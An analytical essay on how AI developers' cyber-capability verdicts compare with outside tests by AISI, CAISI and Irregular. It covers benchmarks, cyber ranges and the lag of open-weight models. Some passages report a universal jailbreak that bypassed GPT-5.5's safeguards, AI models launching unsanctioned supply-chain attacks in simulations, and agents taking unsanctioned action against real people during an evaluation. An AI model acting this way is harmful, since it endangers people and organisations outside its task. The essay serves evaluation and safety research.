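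The Critical model that OpenAI released in November is specialised. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the model was trained to find exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the limits that researchers set. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for its predecessor, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó un modelo de IA que halló 81 fallas graves* (2026). On a test of finding flaws in websites without seeing their code, it scored 40.3% and Astra 32%. ExploitGym is a public benchmark that OpenAI ran itself, although Infobae says OpenAI designed and measured all these tests.

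### Verdicts by comparison with earlier models

In its later system cards, Anthropic often assesses a new model by comparing it with older ones. It judged Claude Sonnet 5 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than Claude Mythos 5, and gave it safeguards similar to those for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Anthropic considered both Opus models more capable than Sonnet 5, so the reasoning is sound if the Opus safeguards were adequate.

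In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic likewise judged the model no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the card, thezvi considered Opus 5 weaker in cyber offence than its general ability would suggest, partly because Anthropic had avoided relevant training.

This method doesn't work for a company's most capable model, because there is no stronger one to compare it with. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in the system card, including Firefox 147. That ranking does not show how close the model is to a dangerous level. The flaws used in the Firefox test had been public for months by then, so later models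 may have learned about them in training.

| Model | In-house cyber tests | Verdict and access | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Cybench, CyberGym, Firefox 147 | A "step-change" in finding and exploiting flaws; selected partners only | Its ability to find and exploit zero-days could also help attackers |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | CTFs, CVE-Bench, 15 range scenarios, VulnLMP | High, below Critical; released with safeguards | No working critical-severity exploit against hardened software |
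| Claude Sonnet 5, 2026 | Four cyber tests | Safeguards similar to those for Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Less capable than both Opus models and Mythos 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Tests including ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym | Strongest cyber capabilities of Anthropic's released models | Results that match or exceed those of Mythos 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Four public benchmarks, two internal tests, expert-led attacks | Critical; broad release with limits on advanced cyber work | Large gains over GPT-5.6 Sol and working attacks on a hardened browser and kernel |

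### Which result would have changed the verdict

Critics often say that developers give scores and a verdict in system cards but seldom say which result would have changed the verdict. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, made this criticism in a 2025 review. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi complained more generally that OpenAI's card was "stingy" compared with Anthropic's and revealed relatively little.

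The criticism applies only partly to OpenAI's decision on GPT-5.5. OpenAI said the model had not independently produced a complete working exploit or any other confirmed result at the Critical level. A reader could infer that such an exploit would have counted heavily towards a Critical rating. OpenAI's later decision on Astra was consistent with this, since that model did build complete exploits and was rated Critical.

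OpenAI did not say beforehand how many exploits, or against which targets, would be enough for a Critical rating. It is also unclear whether any score on the CTFs, CVE-Bench or the cyber ranges could have changed GPT-5.5's rating. If the model had passed the fifteenth range scenario, OpenAI could have made the same argument against a Critical rating.

In the Astra card, OpenAI explains its reasoning more explicitly for biology than for cyber. It gives an indicative threshold for each biology test but no comparable figures for the cyber tests. On one set of 322 virology questions, the threshold is 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 55.78%. OpenAI also counts refusals as correct answers to get a cautious upper estimate. It doesn't apply the thresholds mechanically, but readers can see which biology results it considers worrying.

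The criticism is stronger for Mythos Preview. Anthropic explained why it was worried, but did not say what score on the Firefox test or what kind of zero-day exploit would have made it restrict access, or how much weaker the model would have had to be for a general release. For Sonnet 5, readers can at least infer that the model would have needed stronger safeguards if its result had been close to that of Mythos 5.

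Elsewhere in the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic wrote that the basis for its judgement on whether the model could automate AI research was "inherently difficult" to explain, because the model already did very well on tasks defined clearly enough for a formal test. The same problem arises in cybersecurity once a model has saturated the CTFs. This is a good reason not to rely on a single numerical cut-off, but a developer could still describe in advance the kind of attack that would change its mind. Based on OpenAI's expert-led tests, for example, it might specify a working attack on the public version of a major browser, carried out without human guidance.

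### The advantages and limits of in-house tests

Developers' wider access to their models greatly affects what they can measure. Infobae reports that Astra, with its safeguards on, refused every task in RemoteExploitBench, which tests models on known flaws in business software, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%. An outsider testing the safeguarded Astra would have measured a success rate of zero, even though OpenAI had rated the model Critical.

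Developers can also run unusually thorough tests. Few academic groups could run an agent with 64 assistants on a browser for 41 hours. If a model succeeds under these conditions, that is strong evidence that it has the capability. If it fails, the developer can examine its full reasoning and try again with better tools.

In-house tests, like Irregular's private ones, are hard for outsiders to repeat because many of the tasks and targets are secret, though the secrecy also keeps attackers from learning about unrepaired flaws. The developer chooses which tests to run and when to replace them, and some of these choices affect scores directly. For SEC-bench Pro, a public benchmark on finding flaws in JavaScript engines, OpenAI judged the official grading method inaccurate and added an agent that investigated the cause of each crash. This may well have improved the grading, but the score is not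 directly comparable with one from the official method.

The developer also has an interest in the result, since a lower rating can spare it expensive safeguards and delays, and a higher one can help advertise a security product. Software maintainers can partly check zero-day findings by confirming that a flaw is real and assessing how serious it is. According to CNA, for example, Mozilla classified the 81 Firefox flaws that OpenAI's researchers found with GPT-6 Cyber as high severity. But maintainers cannot tell from a bug report how many attempts the model needed, how much help it had, or how many other targets it failed to break.

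## Outside tests of closed models compared with developers' own verdicts

Outside testers can check more of a developer's verdict than software maintainers can, because they run the model themselves. In April 2024 the British and American governments' institutes, both then called AI Safety Institutes, agreed to test advanced models jointly. According to Britain's AISI, they published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. AISI reports that the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks in early 2024, and that none could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025.

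### AISI's tasks and ranges

AISI's suite has 95 capture-the-flag tasks in four tiers, from technical non-expert to expert, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The advanced tasks include taking apart programs to see how they work, exploiting memory flaws, breaking cryptography and unpacking disguised malware. AISI usually gives recent models five attempts at each task and reports the average success rate for each tier. It allows up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt in the two lower tiers and up to 50 million in the two upper ones.

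AISI has timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks and uses experts' estimates for the rest. It uses these times to calculate a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes with a given reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the horizon at 80% reliability doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had horizons well above that trend.

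The suite has too few hard tasks to measure the full capability of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the smaller budget of 2.5 million tokens, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. The results show that both models are far ahead of their predecessors, but the longest tasks reveal little difference between the two.

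AISI's two ranges are harder. In The Last Ones, the agent starts inside a company network of about 20 machines with no passwords. It has to find weaknesses, steal login details and move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI allows 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI counts completed steps as well as full successes, so an agent that fails near the end scores higher than one that fails at the start.

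### Mythos Preview and Anthropic's verdict

In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16.

AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone had given it access. It wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended networks. The test range had no defenders or defensive tools, so the test could not have settled this.

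These findings support Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was far more capable than its earlier models. But they don't show whether the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, which was Anthropic's main reason for restricting access. AISI built its ranges around common weaknesses such as unpatched software, configuration errors and reused passwords. A model could exploit these very well without being able to find a new flaw in a browser.

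The closest outside evidence on the model's ability to find new flaws comes from a summary in Anthropic's system card. Unnamed outside testers gave an early version of the model several tests of escaping from a sandbox. It was good at escaping through known flaws and configuration errors, but it found no new exploit in a harder test with a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. This result is a reason for caution about how widely the model's zero-day skills apply, though it doesn't contradict Anthropic's discoveries in other software.

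The card's description of the ranges closely matches AISI's, but Anthropic wrote that the corporate network would take an expert over 10 hours, while AISI estimated 20 hours. Anthropic treated the model's failure on the industrial range as a limit on how much it had improved. AISI drew a more cautious conclusion because the model had got stuck before it reached the industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint later finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, so the earlier failure turned out to be weak evidence of what Mythos Preview could eventually do.

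### GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's verdict

AISI's results for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were very close. The Decoder gives their average success rates on the expert tasks as 71.4% and 68.6%, respectively. These percentages are consistent with 21 tasks attempted five times each, which would mean GPT-5.5 succeeded in 75 of 105 attempts and Mythos Preview in 72. Older models scored much lower, with GPT-5.4 at 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 48.6%.

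GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in one to three of 10 attempts, depending on which AISI figure one uses, and the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished it in three of 10. Even one success against three would be weak evidence of a difference, because two equally capable models with four successes between them in 10 attempts each would split them at least that unevenly about 58% of the time.

AISI judged that GPT-5.5's success "may indicate" that it can attack small company networks with weak security from start to finish, assuming the attacker already has access. This is compatible with OpenAI's verdict that the model was High but below Critical, because the Critical threshold concerns hardened targets and The Last Ones is not one. It also means that AISI's tests could not rule out Critical, so OpenAI's judgment that the model fell below that threshold depended on its own search for flaws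 in real software.

The Decoder suggests that, given such similar scores, Anthropic could have skipped its extra caution over Mythos Preview. It also mentions critics' suspicion that Anthropic restricted the model because it was short of computing power. The first point has some merit for weakly defended networks. Withholding Mythos Preview did less to protect them because attackers could soon use GPT-5.5 instead, subject to OpenAI's safeguards. But similar scores on AISI's tasks do not show that the models were equally good at finding and exploiting new flaws in hardened software, which was Anthropic's stated concern.

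AISI's most serious challenge to OpenAI concerned the safeguards. Its experts spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards for any harmful request. According to OpenAI, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query the company had supplied, including in long sessions where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

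OpenAI nevertheless judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It had some other evidence, since the final version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from separate outside testing campaigns. This shows that OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses those campaigns found. But AISI had found a general jailbreak in only six hours, and it had no chance to try again on the final version. AISI's work therefore supports OpenAI's verdict on capability much better than its verdict on risk.

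### Why three testers described GPT-5.5 so differently

The findings of AISI, CAISI and Irregular in OpenAI's card seem to conflict in large part because the testers compared the model with different things.

| Tester and method | Comparison | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | Every model AISI had tested | How often does the model solve set tasks on its own? | Strongest overall, within the margin of error |
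| CAISI, CTFs and a vulnerability discovery benchmark | Earlier GPT models | Does it score higher than its predecessors? | Yes |
| CAISI, experts working with the model | GPT-5.3-Codex | How much more can it do than that model? | Marginally more |
| Irregular, tests and expert judgement | Attackers' existing abilities | How much would it help them? | Significant uplift for novices and moderately skilled operators |

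Irregular's finding of significant uplift and CAISI's finding of a marginal increase can both be correct, because CAISI's experts compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had already rated High. If GPT-5.3-Codex could already help a novice a great deal, a slightly better model would too. AISI's ranking is compatible with both findings, because a model needs only a small lead to rank first.

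Irregular reached its conclusion partly through short tests of single skills. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 98% of attempts at simulated network attacks, 92% at vulnerability research and exploitation, and 54% at evasion (getting past defences undetected). It solved every challenge at least once, including three that GPT-5.4 had never solved. It also did better than GPT-5.4 on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks, where the cost per success fell by a factor of 2.7.

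These are success rates for the model working alone. Irregular inferred the uplift from them and from its experts' knowledge of what attackers find difficult. It noted, for example, that the model sometimes completed tasks requiring niche knowledge that most expert operators lack. The inference is plausible for a novice who could not otherwise write an exploit, but the novice would still have to choose a target, set up the agent and tell whether an attack had worked.

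Irregular's conclusion also comes close to supporting OpenAI's formal verdict. Irregular thought GPT-5.5 might ease some of the bottlenecks that limit large-scale attacks, because the model could find and exploit useful vulnerabilities automatically. This closely matches OpenAI's definition of High. Irregular added that weakness in areas such as operational security would limit the model in real attacks, and the evasion score of 54% is consistent with this.

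AISI's results still conflict somewhat with those of CAISI's experts. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones at least once and GPT-5.3-Codex never did, which looks like more than a marginal increase. However, GPT-5.3-Codex had only five attempts with the full budget in the results AISI published with its Mythos Preview evaluation. A model with a 10% chance of finishing on each attempt would fail all five 59% of the time (0.9^5), so the two models may be closer in capability than the range result suggests.

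The two methods may also bring out different strengths. OpenAI attributed GPT-5.5's gains on its own ranges to persistence. On a range, a model that gives up early fails. An expert working with the model can tell it to continue or suggest another approach, which may help a less persistent model more. CAISI's experts also examined the choice of targets, which AISI's tasks don't test because AISI chooses the target. Without CAISI's scores or a description of the sessions, readers cannot tell how much of the difference these factors explain.

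### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the most detailed outside evidence on the first model OpenAI rated Critical. In FrontierCyber, Irregular's set of attacks on real, current systems, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%) on the same version of the test. Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, which OpenAI used as part of the evidence for its rating of Astra.

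Irregular sorts the challenges by how hard it expects them to be:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | None solved | None solved |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved a slightly smaller share of the Easy challenges than of the Medium or Hard ones. The labels are a poor guide to how difficult the challenges are for these models. Astra clearly outperformed its predecessor in each of the first three groups, but this may not mean it has progressed through increasing levels of difficulty as far as Hard.

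Astra found several zero-days during the tests. In a widely used open-source database, it found a memory flaw and built an exploit that let it run its own code on the server. The exploit required network access to the server and worked on several release lines, including the latest. On an up-to-date mobile device, Astra found a way for an app that was only allowed to read text messages to alter or delete them. It also ran code through the JavaScript engine of a common browser, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, so an attacker would need a further exploit to take over an ordinary user's browser.

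This supports OpenAI's view that Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and can find new flaws in real systems. There is less support for the Critical rating, which concerns hardened targets. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

Astra's failures in Irregular's tests are compatible with the working browser and kernel attacks from OpenAI's expert-led tests. Irregular may have allowed Astra less effort per challenge than OpenAI did, though it does not report its budget. But the rating also depends on whether Astra can succeed against many hardened systems, and Irregular's results offer the least support for that.

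OpenAI gave Astra a higher rating than Irregular's evidence alone would justify, so if it was wrong, it erred on the side of caution. Outside tests usually matter because a developer might make the opposite error and rate its model too low to avoid costly safeguards.

Success rates on Irregular's evasion tests have hardly changed, at 54% for GPT-5.5, 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52% for Astra. Over the same period, the rate for vulnerability research and exploitation reached 100%. If Irregular kept the evasion tasks the same, the weakness it saw in GPT-5.5 remains in the two later models. That weakness would matter most on closely monitored networks, which AISI's ranges don't include.

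Published outside tests cover the leading models unevenly. By late October 2026, AISI's blog had separate posts on the cyber capability of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but none on Mythos 5, Opus 5.5 or any Gemini model. Outside groups may still have tested those models, since their findings can be published elsewhere, as CAISI's on GPT-5.5 were in OpenAI's card. But readers have less to compare with the developers' verdicts on them.

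### Unsanctioned attacks by Astra and Mythos 5

In September 2026, AISI published a test of whether Astra was inclined to attack targets that nobody had asked it to attack. The attacks were supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software or a service to reach the people who rely on it. AISI found that Astra did this more often in simulations than previous OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports rates of 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (automatic filters for dangerous requests) switched off.

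The result is relevant to OpenAI's claim that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, though not directly to whether Astra is Critical. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Both results may be right, because a model can behave better across ordinary coding work and worse in a scenario that offers a chance to attack.

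The rates may also partly reflect skill, since they count only completed attacks. If two models each started an unsanctioned attack in 40% of runs, but one completed a quarter of its attacks and the other three quarters, their rates would be 10% and 30% even though they were equally inclined to attack. Separating inclination from skill would require comparing how often each model started an attack.

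AISI also saw such behaviour outside a simulation, when AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in the incident. The incident shows that an outside test can cause harm, and AISI has since tightened the security of its evaluations. A single incident is not enough to establish how often the model behaves this way or to measure its highest capability.

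### How independent the testers are

Outside testers of closed models depend on the developer for more than access to the model. AISI could not complete its check of GPT-5.5's final safeguards because it did not get a correctly configured version from OpenAI.

Outside testers often have little time. SecureBio, a non-profit, tested GPT-5.5's knowledge of biology from 2 to 9 April, two weeks before the release, on checkpoints that differed slightly from the released model. OpenAI's system card gives no dates for the cyber tests. Anthropic gave its own staff the first version of Mythos Preview on 24 February and announced the model on 7 April. If outsiders received it no earlier than the staff did, they had at most six weeks before the announcement. Anthropic acknowledges that a lack of time severely limited an outside test of the model's ability to do AI research.

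Short tests and early checkpoints usually make a model look weaker than it is. For example, an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, but a newer one succeeded.

The testers are also not fully independent of one another. Irregular and Crystal Peak Security, both security companies, helped build AISI's advanced tasks. If Irregular's designers overlook an important skill, AISI's tests and Irregular's own may both omit it. Agreement between AISI and Irregular is still useful evidence, especially where they used different tasks, but it is weaker than agreement between testers who worked separately.

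Irregular has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers. Its article on Astra praises OpenAI's commitment to testing and security, but also reports the lack of success against fully hardened targets, which is awkward for OpenAI's rating. AISI's jailbreak was more awkward still, and OpenAI described it in its own system card. These cases show that testers who depend on developers do sometimes report unwelcome results, though they can't show how often such results go unpublished.

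When a developer summarises an outside test, it also decides how much detail to include. OpenAI reported AISI's scores with margins of error, but gave only CAISI's conclusions, without scores, the number of tasks or the length of the expert sessions. Readers can find the two estimates for the corporate network, over 10 hours and 20 hours, by comparing the developers' summaries of AISI's work with AISI's own posts. The GPT-5.5 card gives too little detail about CAISI's work for readers to judge what "marginal" meant.

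## Open-weight models measured by developers and two institutes

Outside testers of open-weight models do not have to rely on the developer to supply the right version. If two evaluators run the same weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves) and get different results, the difference must come from their tests or set-ups. In 2026 AISI and CAISI closely examined three such models, all from Chinese companies: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

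The same model files can still run differently on different machines. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran a compressed version of the model on its own servers, because Z.ai seemed to offer that version to its customers. CAISI warned that tests through the companies' online services might give different results. Comparisons with closed models still depend on the American developers, because CAISI tested their models with system-level safeguards switched off, which an outsider cannot do without their help.

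### DeepSeek's claims and CAISI's results

According to DeepSeek's data, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

A badly configured copy of the model could have produced this gap. To guard against this, CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A general fault is therefore unlikely, but GPQA-Diamond does not test tool use, so the check might have missed a fault in how the model used tools.

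For tasks that need tools, CAISI used a simple standard agent that alternates between reasoning and acting. It allowed 1 million weighted tokens per task for hacking exercises and for PortBench, a private programming test, and 500,000 for another programming test. Output tokens count in full, new input tokens at 23% and total input tokens at 2%. The low weight for total input matters because an agent rereads its history at every step. Suppose an agent writes 300,000 tokens and reads 500,000 new ones, and rereading brings its total input to 20 million. Its weighted total is 300,000 + 115,000 + 400,000 = 815,000, within the 1 million limit.

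Most of the disagreement between DeepSeek and CAISI comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro nearly matched Opus 4.6 in mathematics and science, scoring 90% against 91% on GPQA-Diamond, for example. It scored well below Opus 4.6 on PortBench (44% against 60%) and on CTF-Archive-Diamond, CAISI's collection of 285 difficult CTFs (32% against 46%). DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, while CAISI committed to its set in advance.

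Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) reports that critics called the evaluation a "hit piece" and argued that private benchmarks such as PortBench are unfair to open-weight developers, who cannot prepare for them. This objection is weak because a test that nobody can prepare for is better evidence of general skill. V4 Pro also trailed on the public benchmark CTF-Archive-Diamond.

The cyber score has a different weakness. CAISI ran only some of the 285 tasks and estimated the rest with a statistical model adapted from school examinations. The model gives each AI system an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

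P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

Once CAISI has estimated the tasks' difficulties from many systems' results, it can predict how V4 Pro would do on tasks the model never attempted. The prediction may be wrong for a system with an unusual mix of strengths, because the formula allows for only one kind of ability.

CAISI used the same method to combine all its benchmarks into one scale, on which V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999. A 200-point increase multiplies the odds of success by about three, so V4 Pro would have about a 25% chance of solving a task that Opus 4.6 has a 50% chance of solving.

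### Eight months, or four to seven

The British institute AISI estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, compared with the lag of 6 to 10 months it had measured for most of 2025. It gave the models 70 of its short cyber tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt at every level of difficulty, and ten runs on The Last Ones, its simulated corporate network.

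The estimates are easier to compare model by model:

| Open model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all domains | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber only | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
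| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Much of the difference between the "8 months" and "4 months" lags comes from comparing different open models. The 8-month lag is for V4 Pro, released in April, and the 4-month lag is for GLM-5.2, released in June. Both institutes chose Opus 4.6 as the closest match to GLM-5.2 in cyber skills.

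GLM-5.2's lag in CAISI's results grows from about four months to six when subjects other than cyber are included. The choice of domains does not explain V4 Pro's longer lag, because cyber was one of that model's weaker areas in CAISI's tests.

The choice of reference model explains more of the institutes' difference over V4 Pro. AISI matched it with Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and CAISI matched it with GPT-5, released in August 2025. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, interprets AISI's results as placing V4 Pro somewhere between those two models. On that interpretation, the lag is five to eight months and the institutes barely disagree.

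Results also depend on the type of task. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading cyber model even when new. AISI's headline estimate of 4 to 7 months therefore leaves out V4 Pro's poorest result. AISI gives less weight to its cyber ranges because it has few of them. It also notes that a model may stall on one either because it lacks a hacking skill or because it cannot sustain a long plan.

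Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) supports the second explanation for GLM-5.2. Irregular placed the model in a similar range to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with comparable technical depth on short tasks. But GLM-5.2 solved none of the long attacks in CyScenarioBench, where the other three did better.

Z.ai published no cyber scores for GLM-5.2, so these findings don't contradict any cyber claim by the company. It did claim that the model's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found that the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

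A model that is only a few months behind can also be much less capable. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026, two months before GLM-5.2, and were far ahead of earlier models. On the exploit development test ExploitBench, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% and Mythos Preview at 57.2%. GLM-5.2 was "four months behind" because it matched a model from before the April jump. AISI cautioned that its estimate did not predict whether later open models would make the same jump.

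### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published their joint assessment on 23 July, so they had not yet tested a copy they ran themselves. Because of the way K3 was hosted, the institutes ran only some of their cyber tests.

K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to a chart from the institutes, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* repeats that figure. K3 never achieved full code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the US models achieved it on an average of 20. Chance cannot explain a difference that large, since even a model with only a 7% chance of success on each flaw would fail on all 41 just 5% of the time (0.93^41).

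Shen (2026) pointed out in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the institutes did not name the US models. These models were probably newer than Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had scored 57.2% and 40.7% in CAISI's report two weeks earlier. Z.ai later gave Claude Mythos 5 a score of 78.0%, close to the unnamed models' average. Readers need the names to convert the gap in scores into a lag in time, because the same gap means a longer lag behind a model released in April than behind one released in June.

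On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading US models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone directs it and gives it access.

K3 completed the network about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, in April. But K3's average progress was close to the 16 steps AISI had reported for Opus 4.6, a model about five months older, which suggests a longer lag. The average is the better guide to ordinary performance because it uses all ten runs, whereas the milestone depends on a single success.

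K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The US models had their system-level safeguards switched off for the test, but the public versions have them on. The scores therefore overstate how much an ordinary attacker would gain by choosing a US model over K3.

The Decoder suggested that K3 was weak at exploits because Moonshot had trained it on the outputs of Anthropic's models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain few exploits. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of distillation, but Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* reports that some AI experts doubted the accusation. The Decoder's explanation fits the results, but K3 could also be weak at exploits because Moonshot did little cyber training.

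### Whether token limits understate open models

Semafor reports that K3 uses far more tokens than its US counterparts. Critics of the joint test argued that a fixed token limit is unfair to such a model. If K3 needs twice as many tokens for each step of an attack, it will get only half as far before reaching the limit. Moonshot's own benchmark scores avoided this problem. The blogger Zvi writes in *On Kimi K3* that those scores all came from runs at maximum effort, typically with many more tokens than rivals used in similar tests.

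The objection is reasonable for The Last Ones, where the joint report gives K3's progress only up to 100 million tokens. Some of the nine unfinished runs might have gone further with more tokens. The objection is less convincing for ExploitBench. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on that benchmark, it limited the model to 300 messages per task, however long the messages were. If the institutes kept this rule for K3, its heavy use of tokens would not explain why it never achieved full code execution.

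The token budget does not seem to have limited GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones. The model reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model, and it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled.

AISI comes closest to answering the objection in a footnote to its study of the lag. It repeated the comparison on its full set of short tasks with 50 million tokens per task, twenty times the original limit, and the same closed models were still the closest matches for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. This is good evidence that the original limit did not cause the measured lag on short tasks, but the repeat did not cover K3 or the long attacks. AISI also accepts that it probably underestimated open models slightly, because it made no special effort to bring out their best performance.

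Runs with the same token limit also differ in cost. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could buy about 71 runs with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6. The extra runs would help if V4 Pro sometimes succeeded by chance, but not much if it always stalled at the same obstacle.

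One independent test gave open models a better result than the institutes did. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) used ten scenarios based on unpublished flaws that his group had found, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a large American bank. With limits of 5 million and 25 million tokens, GLM 5.1 outperformed Opus 4.6 but not Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. This conflicts with the institutes' finding that GLM 5.1's successor, GLM-5.2, only matched Opus 4.6. Ten scenarios are too few to overturn that finding, but GLM 5.1 is unlikely to have memorised the answers, since the flaws were not public.

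Dual Use's follow-up post, *DeepSeek v4 thinks different*, reported that V4 Pro and GLM 5.1 together matched Opus 4.7. The pair had limits of 10 million and 50 million tokens, twice what each model had alone, so part of the gain may have come from the extra attempts.

Irregular ran the best independent check of K3, using its own copy of the model and different tests. K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a CyScenarioBench challenge, but it completed none of the attacks on real systems in FrontierCyber. Irregular also found that the strongest closed models were still clearly ahead on long attacks. The way the institutes hosted K3 is therefore unlikely to fully explain its weaker results.

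### GLM-5.3 and the dependence on the task

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026 after training it specifically to find vulnerabilities. This time the company published cyber scores, which appear in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 83.8%, a difference of only about ten of the benchmark's 1,507 cases. In Z.ai's results for exploit development, GLM-5.3 did much worse than Mythos 5, scoring 54.4% against 78.0% on ExploitBench and completing 130 tasks against 247 on ExploitGym.

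Outside estimates of GLM-5.3 again seem to conflict, but whether they do depends on which Mythos model Anthropic compared it with. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that NIST placed GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading US systems. Anthropic found it almost level with Mythos, producing working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. If Anthropic used Mythos Preview, which dates from April, the two findings agree, because GLM-5.3 nearly matches that model and was released four months later, in August. If Anthropic used the newer Mythos 5, it rated GLM-5.3's exploit skills closer to those of Mythos 5 than Z.ai did.

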